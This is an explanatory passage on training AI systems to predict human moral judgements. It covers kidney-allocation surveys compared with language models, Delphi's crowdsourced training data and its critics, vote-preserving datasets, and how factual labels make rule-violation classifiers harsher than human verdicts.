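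These accounts don't prove how people decide, since people can invent tidy reasons afterwards. Many interviewees said that adding up weights described their method best, although none could give precise weights. A weighted sum may still predict most choices well. But an exchange that wants to justify a decision by saying it followed the public's reasoning needs a model that reaches its answers the same way the public does.

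### Language models and the same patients

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind chatbots, are trained on large amounts of text to produce text. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine LLMs with the people in three of these studies. McElfresh and colleagues' 14 questions covered age, drinking and dependants. Freedman and colleagues' 28 comparisons showed how people rank whole patients, and Boerstler and colleagues' questions included both clear and contested cases.

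The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally chose as most people did, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. Most people also favoured the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the one with fewer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent.

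Larger differences appeared when attributes conflicted. People generally put age before drinking, but would still favour a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank over a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of other attributes. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked all eight patient types in the same order as people.

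In the contested cases, most models often chose the patient whom most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to years gained and to working hours after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. In the models' choices, a patient's children or lighter drinking also often did not make up for serious crimes.

The models' answers varied much less than people's. Across the 14 questions, 17.31% of human answers went against the majority. For the eight models with published figures, the share of answers that differed from the model's most common choice ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. An exchange relying on one model would therefore lose the minority's views almost entirely. The figures don't show that a model is more consistent than any one person, because they compare one model answering 60 times with many people.

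The models were also inconsistent in some respects. When Dickerson and colleagues removed the record of earlier questions from the prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in five of the 14 cases. Changing the order of the questions changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's preferred patient in six. Across the models, nearly all such changes involved patients with different numbers of dependants.

When flipping a coin was an option, people chose it across most of the questions, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, but still far less than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. In *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a Penn State news article, Hosseini suggests that people may choose the coin because they do not want to be the one who decides. A language model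 has no such responsibility to avoid, so even if it chose the coin as often as people, it might not do so for a similar reason.

### What fine-tuning repaired

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) four smaller models on 30 answers from each of 132 people, or 3,960 in total. They tested the models on each person's other ten answers. The table gives the percentage of answers each model predicted correctly. For comparison, the last two rows show simple models that learned only from the survey.

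| Model | Forced choice, before | Forced choice, after | Coin allowed, before | Coin allowed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |
| Small neural network | – | 77% | – | 67% |

Fine-tuning brought the models' treatment of drinking and dependants closer to people's. The models also began to choose the coin flip, which none of them had done before. But in more than 60% of the cases where they flipped a coin, the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the prompt described the patients but not the respondent, so a model could not tell a person who often used the coin from one who never did.

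The researchers also gave larger language models 20 of a person's earlier answers in the prompt and asked them to predict the other 20. This produced little consistent improvement, and no model exceeded 65% on the forced choices. A small neural network trained on the same 20 answers reached 82%, and it is cheaper to run. The answers contained enough information to predict a person's choices fairly well, but the language models made poor use of it.

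### Which attributes may count

Better predictions would not settle whether a fair kidney exchange should consider age, drinking or dependants. Freedman and colleagues used respondents' views to choose the attributes as well as the weights, and left out race because most people found its use unacceptable. If a majority had approved of using race, the same procedure would have let historical bias into the weights. Some limits therefore have to come from outside the survey.

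Most of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed thought age should count, because younger patients have more years to gain and may face less risk from surgery. Those who objected said that everyone deserves treatment, or that urgent need should come first. A kidney exchange could partly answer the objection by using a medical estimate of the years each patient would gain. The estimate could also distinguish between two 70-year-olds with different prospects, who would otherwise get the same weight because the survey had only eight types of patient. But older patients would still lose most comparisons, and anyone who thinks each person has an equal claim to live would still object.

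People gave two kinds of reason for counting a patient's drinking against them. Some treated it as a sign of how well the patient would look after the kidney, which is a factual question that doctors can answer better than survey respondents. Others thought patients should bear the consequences of their choices. Some interviewees disagreed, saying that the past should not count or that what matters is whether the patient has had treatment for addiction. In the survey by Freedman and colleagues, the drinking took place before diagnosis, and continuing to drink afterwards would have disqualified a patient from the waiting list. So the case for counting it rests either on evidence about relapse or on blame. Blame is a poor basis for deciding who lives, particularly since many people would rather flip a coin than penalise a small difference in drinking.

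The argument for counting dependants is that a transplant for a parent also helps the children, while the argument against is that it disadvantages childless people for a reason unrelated to medical need. Anyone who accepts the first argument has to explain why other benefits to society should not count too. Most interviewees refused to consider how many hours a patient could work, partly because doing so would tie a transplant to productivity. A defender of counting dependants could answer that losing a parent is a far more serious harm than losing a worker, but counting votes cannot establish that moral claim.

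There is still a case for following the majority in a tie. Someone has to go without, the number of transplants stays the same, and a published survey is easier to challenge than a committee's private judgement. But the same patients, such as a 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood, would lose one tie after another, whereas a lottery would give everyone in a tie the same chance. The workers who set the weights were 37 on average, and none was older than 70.

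One interviewee liked that people following a computer's choice would "not have to feel regret or guilt about it", but most wanted a human to make the final decision. No person can search all the possible swaps in a large exchange, so in practice people would have to keep control by choosing the attributes and weights and checking which patients keep losing out.

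## Delphi: learning verdicts on everyday conduct from crowdsourced text

The Moral Machine and the kidney surveys describe every case with a short list of attributes, such as a person's age or drinking habits. No such list could cover everyday conduct, which includes everything from ignoring a friend's phone call to mowing the lawn late at night. In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released Delphi, a language model that takes a description of an act in ordinary English and returns a short verdict. For example, Delphi labels mowing the lawn late at night "rude", but "okay" if you live in the middle of nowhere. Visitors to a public website sent Delphi more than four million queries in its first months.

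### Where the 1.7 million examples came from

Jiang and colleagues trained the first version of Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which they built by merging material from five existing datasets rather than collecting new judgements.

| Dataset | What crowdworkers had done | Examples in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Written rules of thumb about everyday situations | 1,449,134 |
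| Moral Stories | Written stories in which someone follows or breaks a rule | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Picked the less ethical of two acts | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Frames | Marked whether online posts were offensive | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Judged short scenarios with clear answers | 20,948 |

Social Chemistry supplies 87% of the examples. Its situations come from an advice column, a collection of very short stories and two Reddit forums, including "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Crowdworkers read a situation and wrote a rule combining a judgement ("it's rude") with an action ("running the blender at 5am").

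One rule, such as "it's okay to change plans if there's a good reason", can produce six training examples. Four present the action as a statement or a question, with or without the situation that prompted the rule. The other two are the rule itself, which the model should accept, and a reversed version, which it should reject. This rewording makes the model less sensitive to grammar but adds no moral opinions. Social Chemistry has only 292,000 rules, so the Norm Bank contains far fewer than 1.7 million separate judgements.

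Some of the other labels do not come from anyone's verdict on the act. For Moral Stories, crowdworkers received a rule and wrote one action that followed it and one that broke it. Jiang and colleagues labelled the first "good" and the second "bad", so the label records only whether the action fits the rule. They rephrased the posts in Social Bias Frames as acts of saying something, and labelled the offensive ones "bad". They added this dataset to counter racism and sexism, so their own values had some influence on the mixture. ETHICS deliberately leaves out divisive subjects such as capital punishment.

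### From a description to a verdict

Delphi is based on T5, a general language model from Google with 11 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Jiang and colleagues started from a version of T5 that researchers had already trained to answer common-sense questions, because moral judgements often depend on practical knowledge. For example, judging whether it is acceptable to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing that the child could be electrocuted.

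They then trained the model on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours. As in the ten-person example, training looks for the values that make the recorded answers most probable. If s is a description and j the judgement recorded for it, this means minimising

$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(j_n \mid s_n)$$

A recorded judgement adds 0.11 to this sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. Unlike the earlier models, Delphi has no single parameter for age or the number of lives, so nobody can look up how much weight it gives to either.

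Delphi handles three forms of question. In the free-form mode, it classifies an act as good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual) and adds a phrase such as "it's rude". In the yes/no mode, it accepts or rejects a moral claim, for example answering "no, we should" to "we should not pay women and men equally". The third mode compares two acts, using the examples from Scruples. Jiang and colleagues do not consider comparison an intended use and leave it out of their main accuracy figures.

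### Agreement with the same crowd

Jiang and colleagues' headline accuracy figure for Delphi is 92.8%, the average of its results on free-form and yes/no answers. For both, three crowdworkers rated whether Delphi's phrase was a plausible judgement, and the majority decided. The table compares these ratings with simpler tests, which check Delphi's classification against the recorded label. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model when Delphi came out, was given 30 solved examples in its prompt here.

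| Test | Delphi | GPT-3 | Always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form: good, discretionary or bad | 80.4% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| Free-form: bad or not bad | 93.5% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Yes/no | 98.0% | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Free-form phrase rated plausible | 91.2% | 83.9% | – |
| Yes/no phrase rated plausible | 94.3% | 81.6% | – |

Delphi does better on every test, but its lead varies. On free-form questions, it leads by about 31 points when the model must choose among three labels and by 7 points when people rate the phrases. Part of the lead probably comes from having learned the Norm Bank's conventions. Eating apples, for instance, could reasonably count as either good or discretionary, and Delphi had 1.4 million examples from which to learn which label crowdworkers would choose.

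Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) add a score of 79.5% for GPT-4 in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, a revised account in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and was given no solved examples, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

All these figures measure agreement with crowdworkers. The training and test examples come from the same datasets, so similar kinds of people wrote both, and the people who rated the phrases came from Mechanical Turk too. If the crowdworkers share a prejudice, a model that reproduces it will score higher than one that doesn't. An accuracy of 92.8% therefore can't show that Delphi's verdicts are right, or that other people would accept them.

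Adding more judgements from the same crowd also brings diminishing returns. A model trained on 0.1% of the data, about 1,400 examples, reached 86.9%, and the remaining 1.39 million examples raised this to 93.2%. Variety was more useful than quantity, as a small mixture of simple and detailed situations produced a better model than a set of simple ones seven times as large.

Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations by adding details to simple acts. Delphi got 88.7% of these right, compared with GPT-3's best score of 75.4%. This is better evidence that Delphi can handle new cases, although the same researchers built the model and chose the test.

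### Verdicts that turn on wording

Delphi's verdict on killing a bear is "it's wrong". The verdict changes to "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, but returns to "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. Most people would probably agree with all three verdicts.

Other changes are harder to defend. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi classed spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi classed "becoming a robot" as bad but "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable. In these cases Delphi seems to have reacted to familiar phrases more than to anything of moral importance.

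Visitors to the Delphi website soon found inputs that produced racist or sexist verdicts, or approval of genocide. The queries Delphi got wrong included "mass genocide for greater good", which adds an attractive purpose to a monstrous act, and "black people walking towards you at night". Within days of the launch, the institute added a disclaimer, and it later made visitors tick three boxes before asking anything.

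Naming a country sometimes changed the verdict correctly. The verdict on greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek was "normal" for France and "rude" for Vietnam. But the verdict on eating with the left hand was "normal" for India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean.

### Human rights as a test of bias

To measure bias more systematically, Jiang and colleagues combined each of 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with each of 213 identities, producing 8,094 statements such as "women have the right to equal pay". They assumed that everyone has all 38 rights, so they counted any disagreement from Delphi as bias.

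Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. Poor and homeless people fared worst, along with people from places such as North Korea and the Middle East. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the rate fell to 0.19%, or about 15 statements. The first wording is ambiguous, because someone who disagrees that people from North Korea "have the right" to something may mean only that their government denies it to them. Some of the 105 disagreements may therefore accurately describe an unjust world. Those that remained are clearer evidence of prejudice.

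The test may also miss a great deal. Delphi made no errors about gender, but it is easy to agree that women have a right to equal pay. A model could pass the test and still judge a mother more harshly than a father for working late, and Delphi was meant mainly for everyday verdicts of that kind.

A later version, Delphi+, also learned from queries submitted by the website's visitors. Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 of these, including many about race, gender and other identities. At least three crowdworkers checked Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it wrong. The table gives the share of "have the right" statements that each version rejected.

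| Identities | Delphi | Delphi+ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.30% | 0.68% |
| Social and economic status | 6.07% | 2.02% |
| Continent of origin | 2.96% | 2.30% |
| Country of origin | 1.81% | 1.10% |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.63% | 0.13% |
| Religion | 0.22% | 0.44% |

The error rate roughly halved, while accuracy on the Norm Bank barely changed. The improvement came from choosing which questions to ask the crowd, so it depends on someone first noticing a gap. The crowdworkers may also have made too few corrections because they saw Delphi's answer before giving their own, a weakness shared by the Moral Machine's sliders.

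### Adding rules to the model

The 2025 article also describes a hybrid of Delphi and written rules. The system splits the description of an act into parts, rewords it, and collects Delphi's verdict on each version. It then adds verdicts from ten principles, such as "do not kill", that the philosopher Bernard Gert thought most thoughtful people follow. Where verdicts conflict, the system searches for the highest-scoring set to keep. Keeping Delphi's verdict on the whole act adds three points, keeping a verdict on a part or from a rule adds one, and each conflict removed adds one.

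Suppose Delphi's verdict on "performing genocide if it creates jobs" is positive, but its verdict on "performing genocide" is negative, as are the verdicts from three rules. The positive verdict is worth 3 points and conflicts with all four negative ones, which are worth 4 points in total. Removing the conflicts earns another 4 points. Keeping every verdict therefore earns 3 + 4 = 7 points, dropping the positive one earns 4 + 4 = 8, and dropping the four negative ones earns 3 + 4 = 7. The system drops the positive verdict, which leaves only verdicts against the act.

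Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on difficult queries from the website and fell by 2 points on the Norm Bank. The fall may mean that the rules introduced mistakes, or that they corrected some of the crowd's. The test cannot show which, because it treats the crowd's labels as correct. The system also makes errors easier to trace, because anyone can see which rules and partial verdicts led to the result, though not why Delphi gave each partial verdict.

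### Public opinion as a moral verdict

Talat, Blix and colleagues argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) that better accuracy would not solve the main problems with Delphi, and they call such models "unsafe at any accuracy". A first version of their critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), appeared the month after Delphi's release.

Their central objection is that Delphi presents an average of opinions as a moral verdict. They compare this with a well-known contest to guess the weight of an ox, where the average guess was very close to the truth. Differences between those guesses can be treated as errors because anyone can check the ox's weight, but measurement can't settle a moral disagreement. In some parts of Europe, most people hold prejudices against Roma, and an average of their opinions would endorse discrimination. Majorities have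 also defended slavery, and opinion changed in later generations partly because dissenters argued against the majority view.

If 60% of people call an act rude and 40% call it fine, a well-fitted model gives the two verdicts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so training does not force it to average them. The minority view is lost when the website shows only the most likely verdict. Showing both probabilities would answer part of the objection, because visitors would see an estimate of how opinion is split instead of a single verdict.

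Talat and colleagues also object to who provided the labels. The crowdworkers are overwhelmingly white and American in the source datasets that give demographic details, and much of the material they judged came from Reddit. This is sampling bias. Delphi answers questions from anywhere, so it may judge people who had no part in producing its labels.

Many of the labels are not moral judgements. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which is health advice. Its verdict on drinking coffee is "you shouldn't" for both Mormons and pregnant women, without giving the reason, which is a religious rule for Mormons and a medical concern for pregnant women.

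The lack of reasons is the most serious of these problems. Talat and colleagues see ethics as a continuing debate in which people must be able to question norms and demand a justification. A person who calls an act rude can explain why and may change their mind, but Delphi only returns a phrase. Nobody takes responsibility for that answer, since the crowdworkers never saw the new question and the researchers say they do not endorse the answers. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), which probes Delphi's moral principles, refers to a related criticism that such training mixes conflicting values without making clear which ones the model has learned.

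As an alternative, Talat and colleagues point to the seat belt, which protects people without any model of ethics. Engineers can reduce the harm that AI systems do in similarly direct ways. This works well for known dangers but is less useful when a chatbot has to answer an unforeseen question about how to treat a friend.

### The developers' reply

Jiang and colleagues answer that Delphi describes people's moral judgements and does not prescribe what people should do. They based it on the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgements of particular cases and look for the patterns behind them. They also argue that programming principles by hand would require scientists to impose their own values on everyone else, which is not a scientist's proper role.

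The defence is less convincing when Delphi influences what another system does. In one experiment, a story-writing model proposed five next sentences and used Delphi's scores to choose one. Readers rated the resulting stories 12% to 31% higher than the best alternatives on qualities such as care and fairness. That is a useful result, but steering stories towards what the crowd approves of is a prescriptive use of Delphi.

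The two sides disagree less about shared prejudice than they first seem to. By 1971, Rawls had concluded that ethics must "work from both ends", using principles of justice and common opinion to correct each other. Jiang and colleagues accept this and present Delphi+ and the hybrid system as first steps. But someone must decide that a principle should override common opinion, so the scientists cannot avoid imposing some of their own values.

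The 2025 article makes narrower claims than the original. It says that Delphi predicts the judgements of "US participants", describes the crowdworkers as mainly educated and white, and says Delphi is not ready to serve as an authority on everyday ethics. It defends including manners alongside morals, arguing that psychologists have found no coherent line between them. This reasonably justifies including rudeness in libraries, but not a soy allergy, which involves neither manners nor morals.

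The article cites the critique when it rejects the view that moral disagreement makes the project "a fool's errand". Jiang and colleagues point to similarities between moral systems found in law, anthropology and psychology. One study they cite is the 42-country comparison of trolley judgements, whose respondents were mostly young, educated men. Even if its results hold more widely, agreement that killing is usually wrong would not settle the everyday questions that Delphi answers. Such agreement also would not meet the demand for reasons, because people can agree on a verdict without being able to justify it.

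### Keeping every vote

Delphi used only a small part of *Scruples*, the pairs of acts. The larger part, which shows how a dataset can preserve disagreement, contains 32,766 stories from "Am I the Asshole?" and 626,714 verdicts from commenters (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020). In a sample of the stories, 54.4% of verdicts blamed the other person, 29.8% the story's author, 4.8% everybody and 8.9% nobody, while 2.1% asked for more information. The typical story had eight verdicts.

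Instead of keeping only the most common verdict, Scruples keeps the count for each. Accuracy is a poor measure for such data because it ignores how divided people are. Lourie and colleagues mainly used cross-entropy, which compares the share of votes q for each verdict with the predicted share p:

$$H = -\sum_j q_j \log p_j$$

Suppose six people blame the author and four blame the other person. A model that predicts 60% and 40% scores 0.67, and one that predicts 95% and 5% scores 1.23. Both predict the majority verdict correctly, so their accuracy is the same, but the second has a much worse score because it gives only 5% to the verdict that four out of ten people chose.

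A prediction of 50% is also ambiguous. It can mean that people are likely to be evenly divided, or that the model has too little information to predict how they will vote. Lourie and colleagues separate the two by having the model predict a Dirichlet distribution over possible vote splits, which is defined by a positive number α for each verdict. The expected share of votes for a verdict is its α divided by the total, and a larger total means greater confidence. With two verdicts, values of 1 and 1 give an expected split of 50–50 but make every split equally likely. Values of 50 and 50 give the same expected split, but the actual split typically differs from it by only about 5 percentage points.

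They compared several ways of training the same language model, RoBERTa, on the stories:

| What the model learned from | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Only the most common verdict | 1.043 |
| The share of votes for each verdict | 1.027 |
| All the votes, with a Dirichlet distribution | 1.027 |
| Every vote as a separate example | 1.045 |
| Estimated best possible score | 0.735 |

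Two of the three methods that used all the votes did slightly better than training on the most common verdict. Treating every vote as a separate example did not help, probably because a few stories with thousands of votes dominated the training. The gains were tiny compared with the gap to the best possible score. Models did much better on pairs of short phrases, which suggests the main difficulty was following a long and complicated story. RoBERTa is far weaker than current models, so the gap may now be smaller.

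### Whether a minority gains from this

A model that learns from every vote retains some information about minority views, but its verdicts are not necessarily fairer. Suppose a religious minority makes up 5% of the voters and 30% of the people a system will affect, and everyone in the minority finds a certain joke offensive while nobody else does. A dataset that keeps only the most common verdict records no objection. One that keeps every vote records 5%, which is closer to the 30% of affected people who object but still 25 percentage points too low. If the system prints only the likeliest verdict, the verdict will be that the joke is fine, whichever dataset the system was trained on.

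The spread of votes is useful when the system acts on it, such as by reporting that people disagree or passing the question to a person. But a 5% objection looks the same whether it comes from a group with a particular reason to object or from people who misread the story. Scruples does not record the voters' backgrounds, so Lourie and colleagues could not test whether their method treated any group better.

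More recent work has not settled how to treat disagreement between people. For the hybrid system, Jiang and colleagues had five people judge each difficult query and reported results separately for queries on which all five agreed and those on which they did not. But the majority still determined the correct answer, so when people split three to two, a model that sided with the two was marked wrong. The article recommends research on "pluralistic value alignment", which aims to represent a wider range of values in AI systems.

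Keeping the disagreement in the training data is also not enough to predict who will disagree, since Dickerson and colleagues' fine-tuned models missed the coin flips.

Recording who gave each answer would let a model make separate predictions for different groups. Small groups would still be a problem because they provide few answers, and pooling those answers with everyone else's would pull predictions for those groups towards the majority view.

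## Labels for rule-breaking: asking for facts or asking for a verdict

Delphi judged conduct in general, but many systems only have to detect whether someone has broken a particular rule. One method is to have annotators mark the facts that the rule mentions, train a model to recognise those facts, and add an if-then step, such as "if a comment contains obscene language, it breaks the forum's rules". *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives the same results as asking people directly whether an item breaks the rule. The factual questions led to more items being counted as violations, although the two methods should logically agree.

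### Two ways to label the same photograph

The researchers invented four rules based on real dress codes, school meal policies, pet rules and forum guidelines. Each rule lists three features, and an item breaks the rule if it has any of them. Identifying the features doesn't require specialist knowledge or guessing someone's intentions, but some are matters of opinion, such as how big a dog must be to count as large.

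One group of annotators said whether an item had each of three features, without seeing the rule. If someone answered yes to any feature, the researchers recorded a violation, which is a factual label. Another group read the rule and said whether the item broke it, which is a verdict label. They then marked the features that justified their answer. Each dataset had 2,000 items, and 20 people gave every item each type of label. The 3,373 participants were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and Canada, and nobody labelled the same dataset both ways.

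| Dataset | An item breaks the rule if it... | Annotators (factual / verdict) | Extra violations from factual labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | shows a lot of skin, has text or images on it, or includes short shorts or a short skirt | 439 / 601 | Under 8 |
| Meal | is high in sugar, has a lot of fried food, or lacks a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 241 / 262 | 15 to 20 |
| Pet | is a dog that is large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking | 402 / 573 | 15 to 20 |
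| Comment | is negative about race, gender or similar traits, is threatening, or is obscene | 268 / 258 | Under 8 |

The last column averages over items, including some on which the verdicts were harsher. Regardless of direction, the average difference between the two kinds of label was about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and pets.

The gap was generally wider for items that divided the annotators. The two sets of 20 answers differed by a statistically significant amount for 37.8% of all meals, and for 63% of meals on which at least 20% of the factual labels disagreed with the rest. They differed significantly for only 3.5% of comments, and a test at the usual 5% threshold can flag that many by chance. The evidence of a gap for comments therefore comes from the average over all 2,000, where the difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

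### Why the verdicts are milder

Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the labels differed only because the people giving verdicts knew the setting, which can change the answer to a factual question. An outfit that shows a lot of skin for an office may not do so for a night out. A third group answered the factual questions after learning the setting, for example that the dogs should not be "out of place in small indoor spaces". Their labels still differed significantly from the verdicts in all four datasets. For meals and pets, learning the setting made no significant difference to the factual labels.

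The researchers checked several other explanations on part of the data. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, rather than whether it broke the rule, made no significant difference. The order in which they asked for the verdict and the features also made no significant difference, although earlier research had found jurors less likely to convict if they first estimated the probability of guilt. Differences in age and gender between the groups did not explain the gap. Prejudice is an unlikely cause of the gap for meals and dogs, which do not belong to protected groups.

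The if-then step could contribute to the gap. Suppose that each of three doubtful features independently gets a yes from 10% of annotators. Then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of annotators will say yes to at least one feature, and the researchers will record a violation for each of those annotators. Someone giving a single verdict might see the same three weak signs and decide that the item doesn't break the rule. This can't be the whole explanation, because the factual group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often.

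Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. Suppose an annotator thinks there is a probability p that a dog is aggressive. Saying yes minimises the expected cost of a mistake when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{false yes}}}{c_{\text{false yes}} + c_{\text{false no}}}$$

where each c is the cost of that kind of mistake. If both mistakes are equally bad, the annotator says yes whenever p is above one half. If wrongly condemning a dog is twice as bad as wrongly clearing it, p must be above two thirds. An annotator who is 60% sure would therefore call the dog aggressive but would not say that it breaks the rule.

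This explanation fits the wider gaps on disputed items, since a higher threshold matters only in close cases. But if it were right, we would also expect the most lenience where a person has the most to lose, and the gaps were larger for meals than for people's clothes or comments. That may be because more of the meals were close cases. In Zewe's MIT News article *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*, Balagopalan said the researchers "didn't explicitly test why this happens".

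A rule's purpose may also affect the verdict. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that some language models, much like people, respond to both a rule's wording and its purpose when judging violations. A person who knows that a pet rule exists to keep neighbours safe might excuse a large but placid dog. The third group knew roughly what the rule was for, but they were still asked about the dog's size, grooming and apparent aggression.

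### The gap in the trained models

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained one model on factual labels and another on verdict labels, using ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the photographs and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. They tested how well each model predicted the verdict labels of items it had not seen. In all four datasets, the model trained on factual labels was less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations.

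For comments, training ALBERT on verdict labels instead of factual ones improved accuracy by 5.54%. Switching to BERT, a larger model, while keeping the factual labels improved it by only 2.12%. These figures are uncertain because results for comments varied considerably between training runs and the accuracy gap was not significant in every test.

The researchers also found that using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise, or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. A developer could therefore do as well with a small set of verdict labels as with a much larger set of factual labels.

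In a preliminary analysis, the model trained on factual labels flagged more violations than the model trained on verdicts, by 13.48 percentage points for comments mentioning men and 14.55 for those mentioning women. The one-point difference between these figures is too small to establish unequal treatment without further testing. Both figures are well above the gap of under 8 points in the comment labels, although they cover only some of the comments. One possible reason for the larger gap is that a model turns a divided vote into a single answer.

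Suppose 1,000 people in an apartment building each own a dog. Of these dogs, 200 clearly break the pet rule, 700 clearly do not, and 100 are close cases. For each close case, 60% of annotators say a listed feature is present, but only 40% say the dog breaks the rule. The table shows how many owners would be found in breach if a single annotator judged each dog, and how many if a model always gave the majority's answer.

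| | One annotator per dog | Model that follows the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Factual labels | 260 | 300 |
| Verdict labels | 240 | 200 |
| Extra owners in breach | 20 | 100 |

Asking for facts instead of a verdict puts 20 more owners per thousand in breach when individuals decide, but 100 more when the model decides. A third of the 300 owners that the model flags have dogs that most people would have allowed.

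The number of extra violations depends on how many close cases there are. Balagopalan and colleagues deliberately chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap would probably be smaller in a random sample of dogs or comments. All their rules prohibit something. If a rule instead required something, such as a hard hat, and annotators were quick to say they saw one, reusing factual labels could make a system too lenient.

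### Reusing labels to judge people

Annotators who call a dog large are giving an opinion about its size. They may not know that a developer will combine their answers with a rule about pets, and they might have been more forgiving if they had known. A system trained on such labels can therefore be harsher than any of its annotators intended, which is another case of measurement bias.

Nobody knows how common the practice is, because developers rarely disclose how they collected their labels. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that it is standard. They cite systems for detecting toxic comments, checking clothing on construction sites and supervising online exams, but found no public example of a system that automates verdicts from factual labels alone.

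A defender of factual labels could say that the verdicts are wrong. If the rule bans large dogs and a dog is large, letting it stay means not applying the rule. Lenience can also be unfair if annotators give some people the benefit of the doubt more readily than others, and a model trained on their verdicts would reproduce that historical bias. The experiment can't show which label is correct, because nobody measured the dogs. But a system presented as reproducing human judgements of rule-breaking should still be tested against those judgements. A developer who wants a stricter standard should choose it openly rather than get it by accident from the wording of a questionnaire.

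Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that developers disclose the questions their annotators answered and use verdict labels to test any system that judges people. Further training on a small number of verdict labels might also help, but they had not tried it. Cost is a weak reason to skip the test, since the researchers paid just under $24,000 for all four datasets, or about $3 per item for answers from 60 people. Verdicts from experts or carefully designed panels would cost more, and nobody in this experiment had legal or medical training.

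### Related experiments

There seems to be no direct replication with new annotators, but other work confirms that the way a question is asked can affect both labels and models. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task that involved labelling hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 tweets. The versions used the same definitions and differed only in the layout and order of the questions. The share of labels reporting hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, and models trained on the different versions made different predictions. That 6.7-point range is nearly as wide as the factual–verdict gap can be for clothing and comments, so layout might account for part of the smaller gaps, but it is less likely to explain gaps of 15 to 20 points.

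Language models can also judge more harshly when they check one rule at a time. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published rules for its own models. In one conversation, a chatbot advised a parent to try giving a 10-year-old melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when given the whole set.

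The overall verdict conflicted with the separate ones in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Some increase is expected, because a 2% chance of a false alarm on each of 57 independent checks gives a 68% chance of at least one. But the models also became more lenient about individual rules. Between 65% and 79% of rules received significantly different judgements in the full set, almost always milder ones. Both questions ask for a verdict, so the experiment supports the idea that judging piece by piece is harsher, but it doesn't show that asking for facts gives different results from asking for a verdict.

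More detailed rules can also reduce over-flagging. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had models moderate posts from the social network Bluesky. When given only short descriptions of prohibited content, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the flags. Those rules include exceptions, so the models had new information as well as a different task.

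Even with the full policy, the models were stricter than people. The annotators found 27 violations in 1,000 random posts. The published accuracy figures imply that Gemini 3.5 flagged about 33 posts, 15 of them wrongly, and that GPT-5.6 flagged about 50, 35 of them wrongly.

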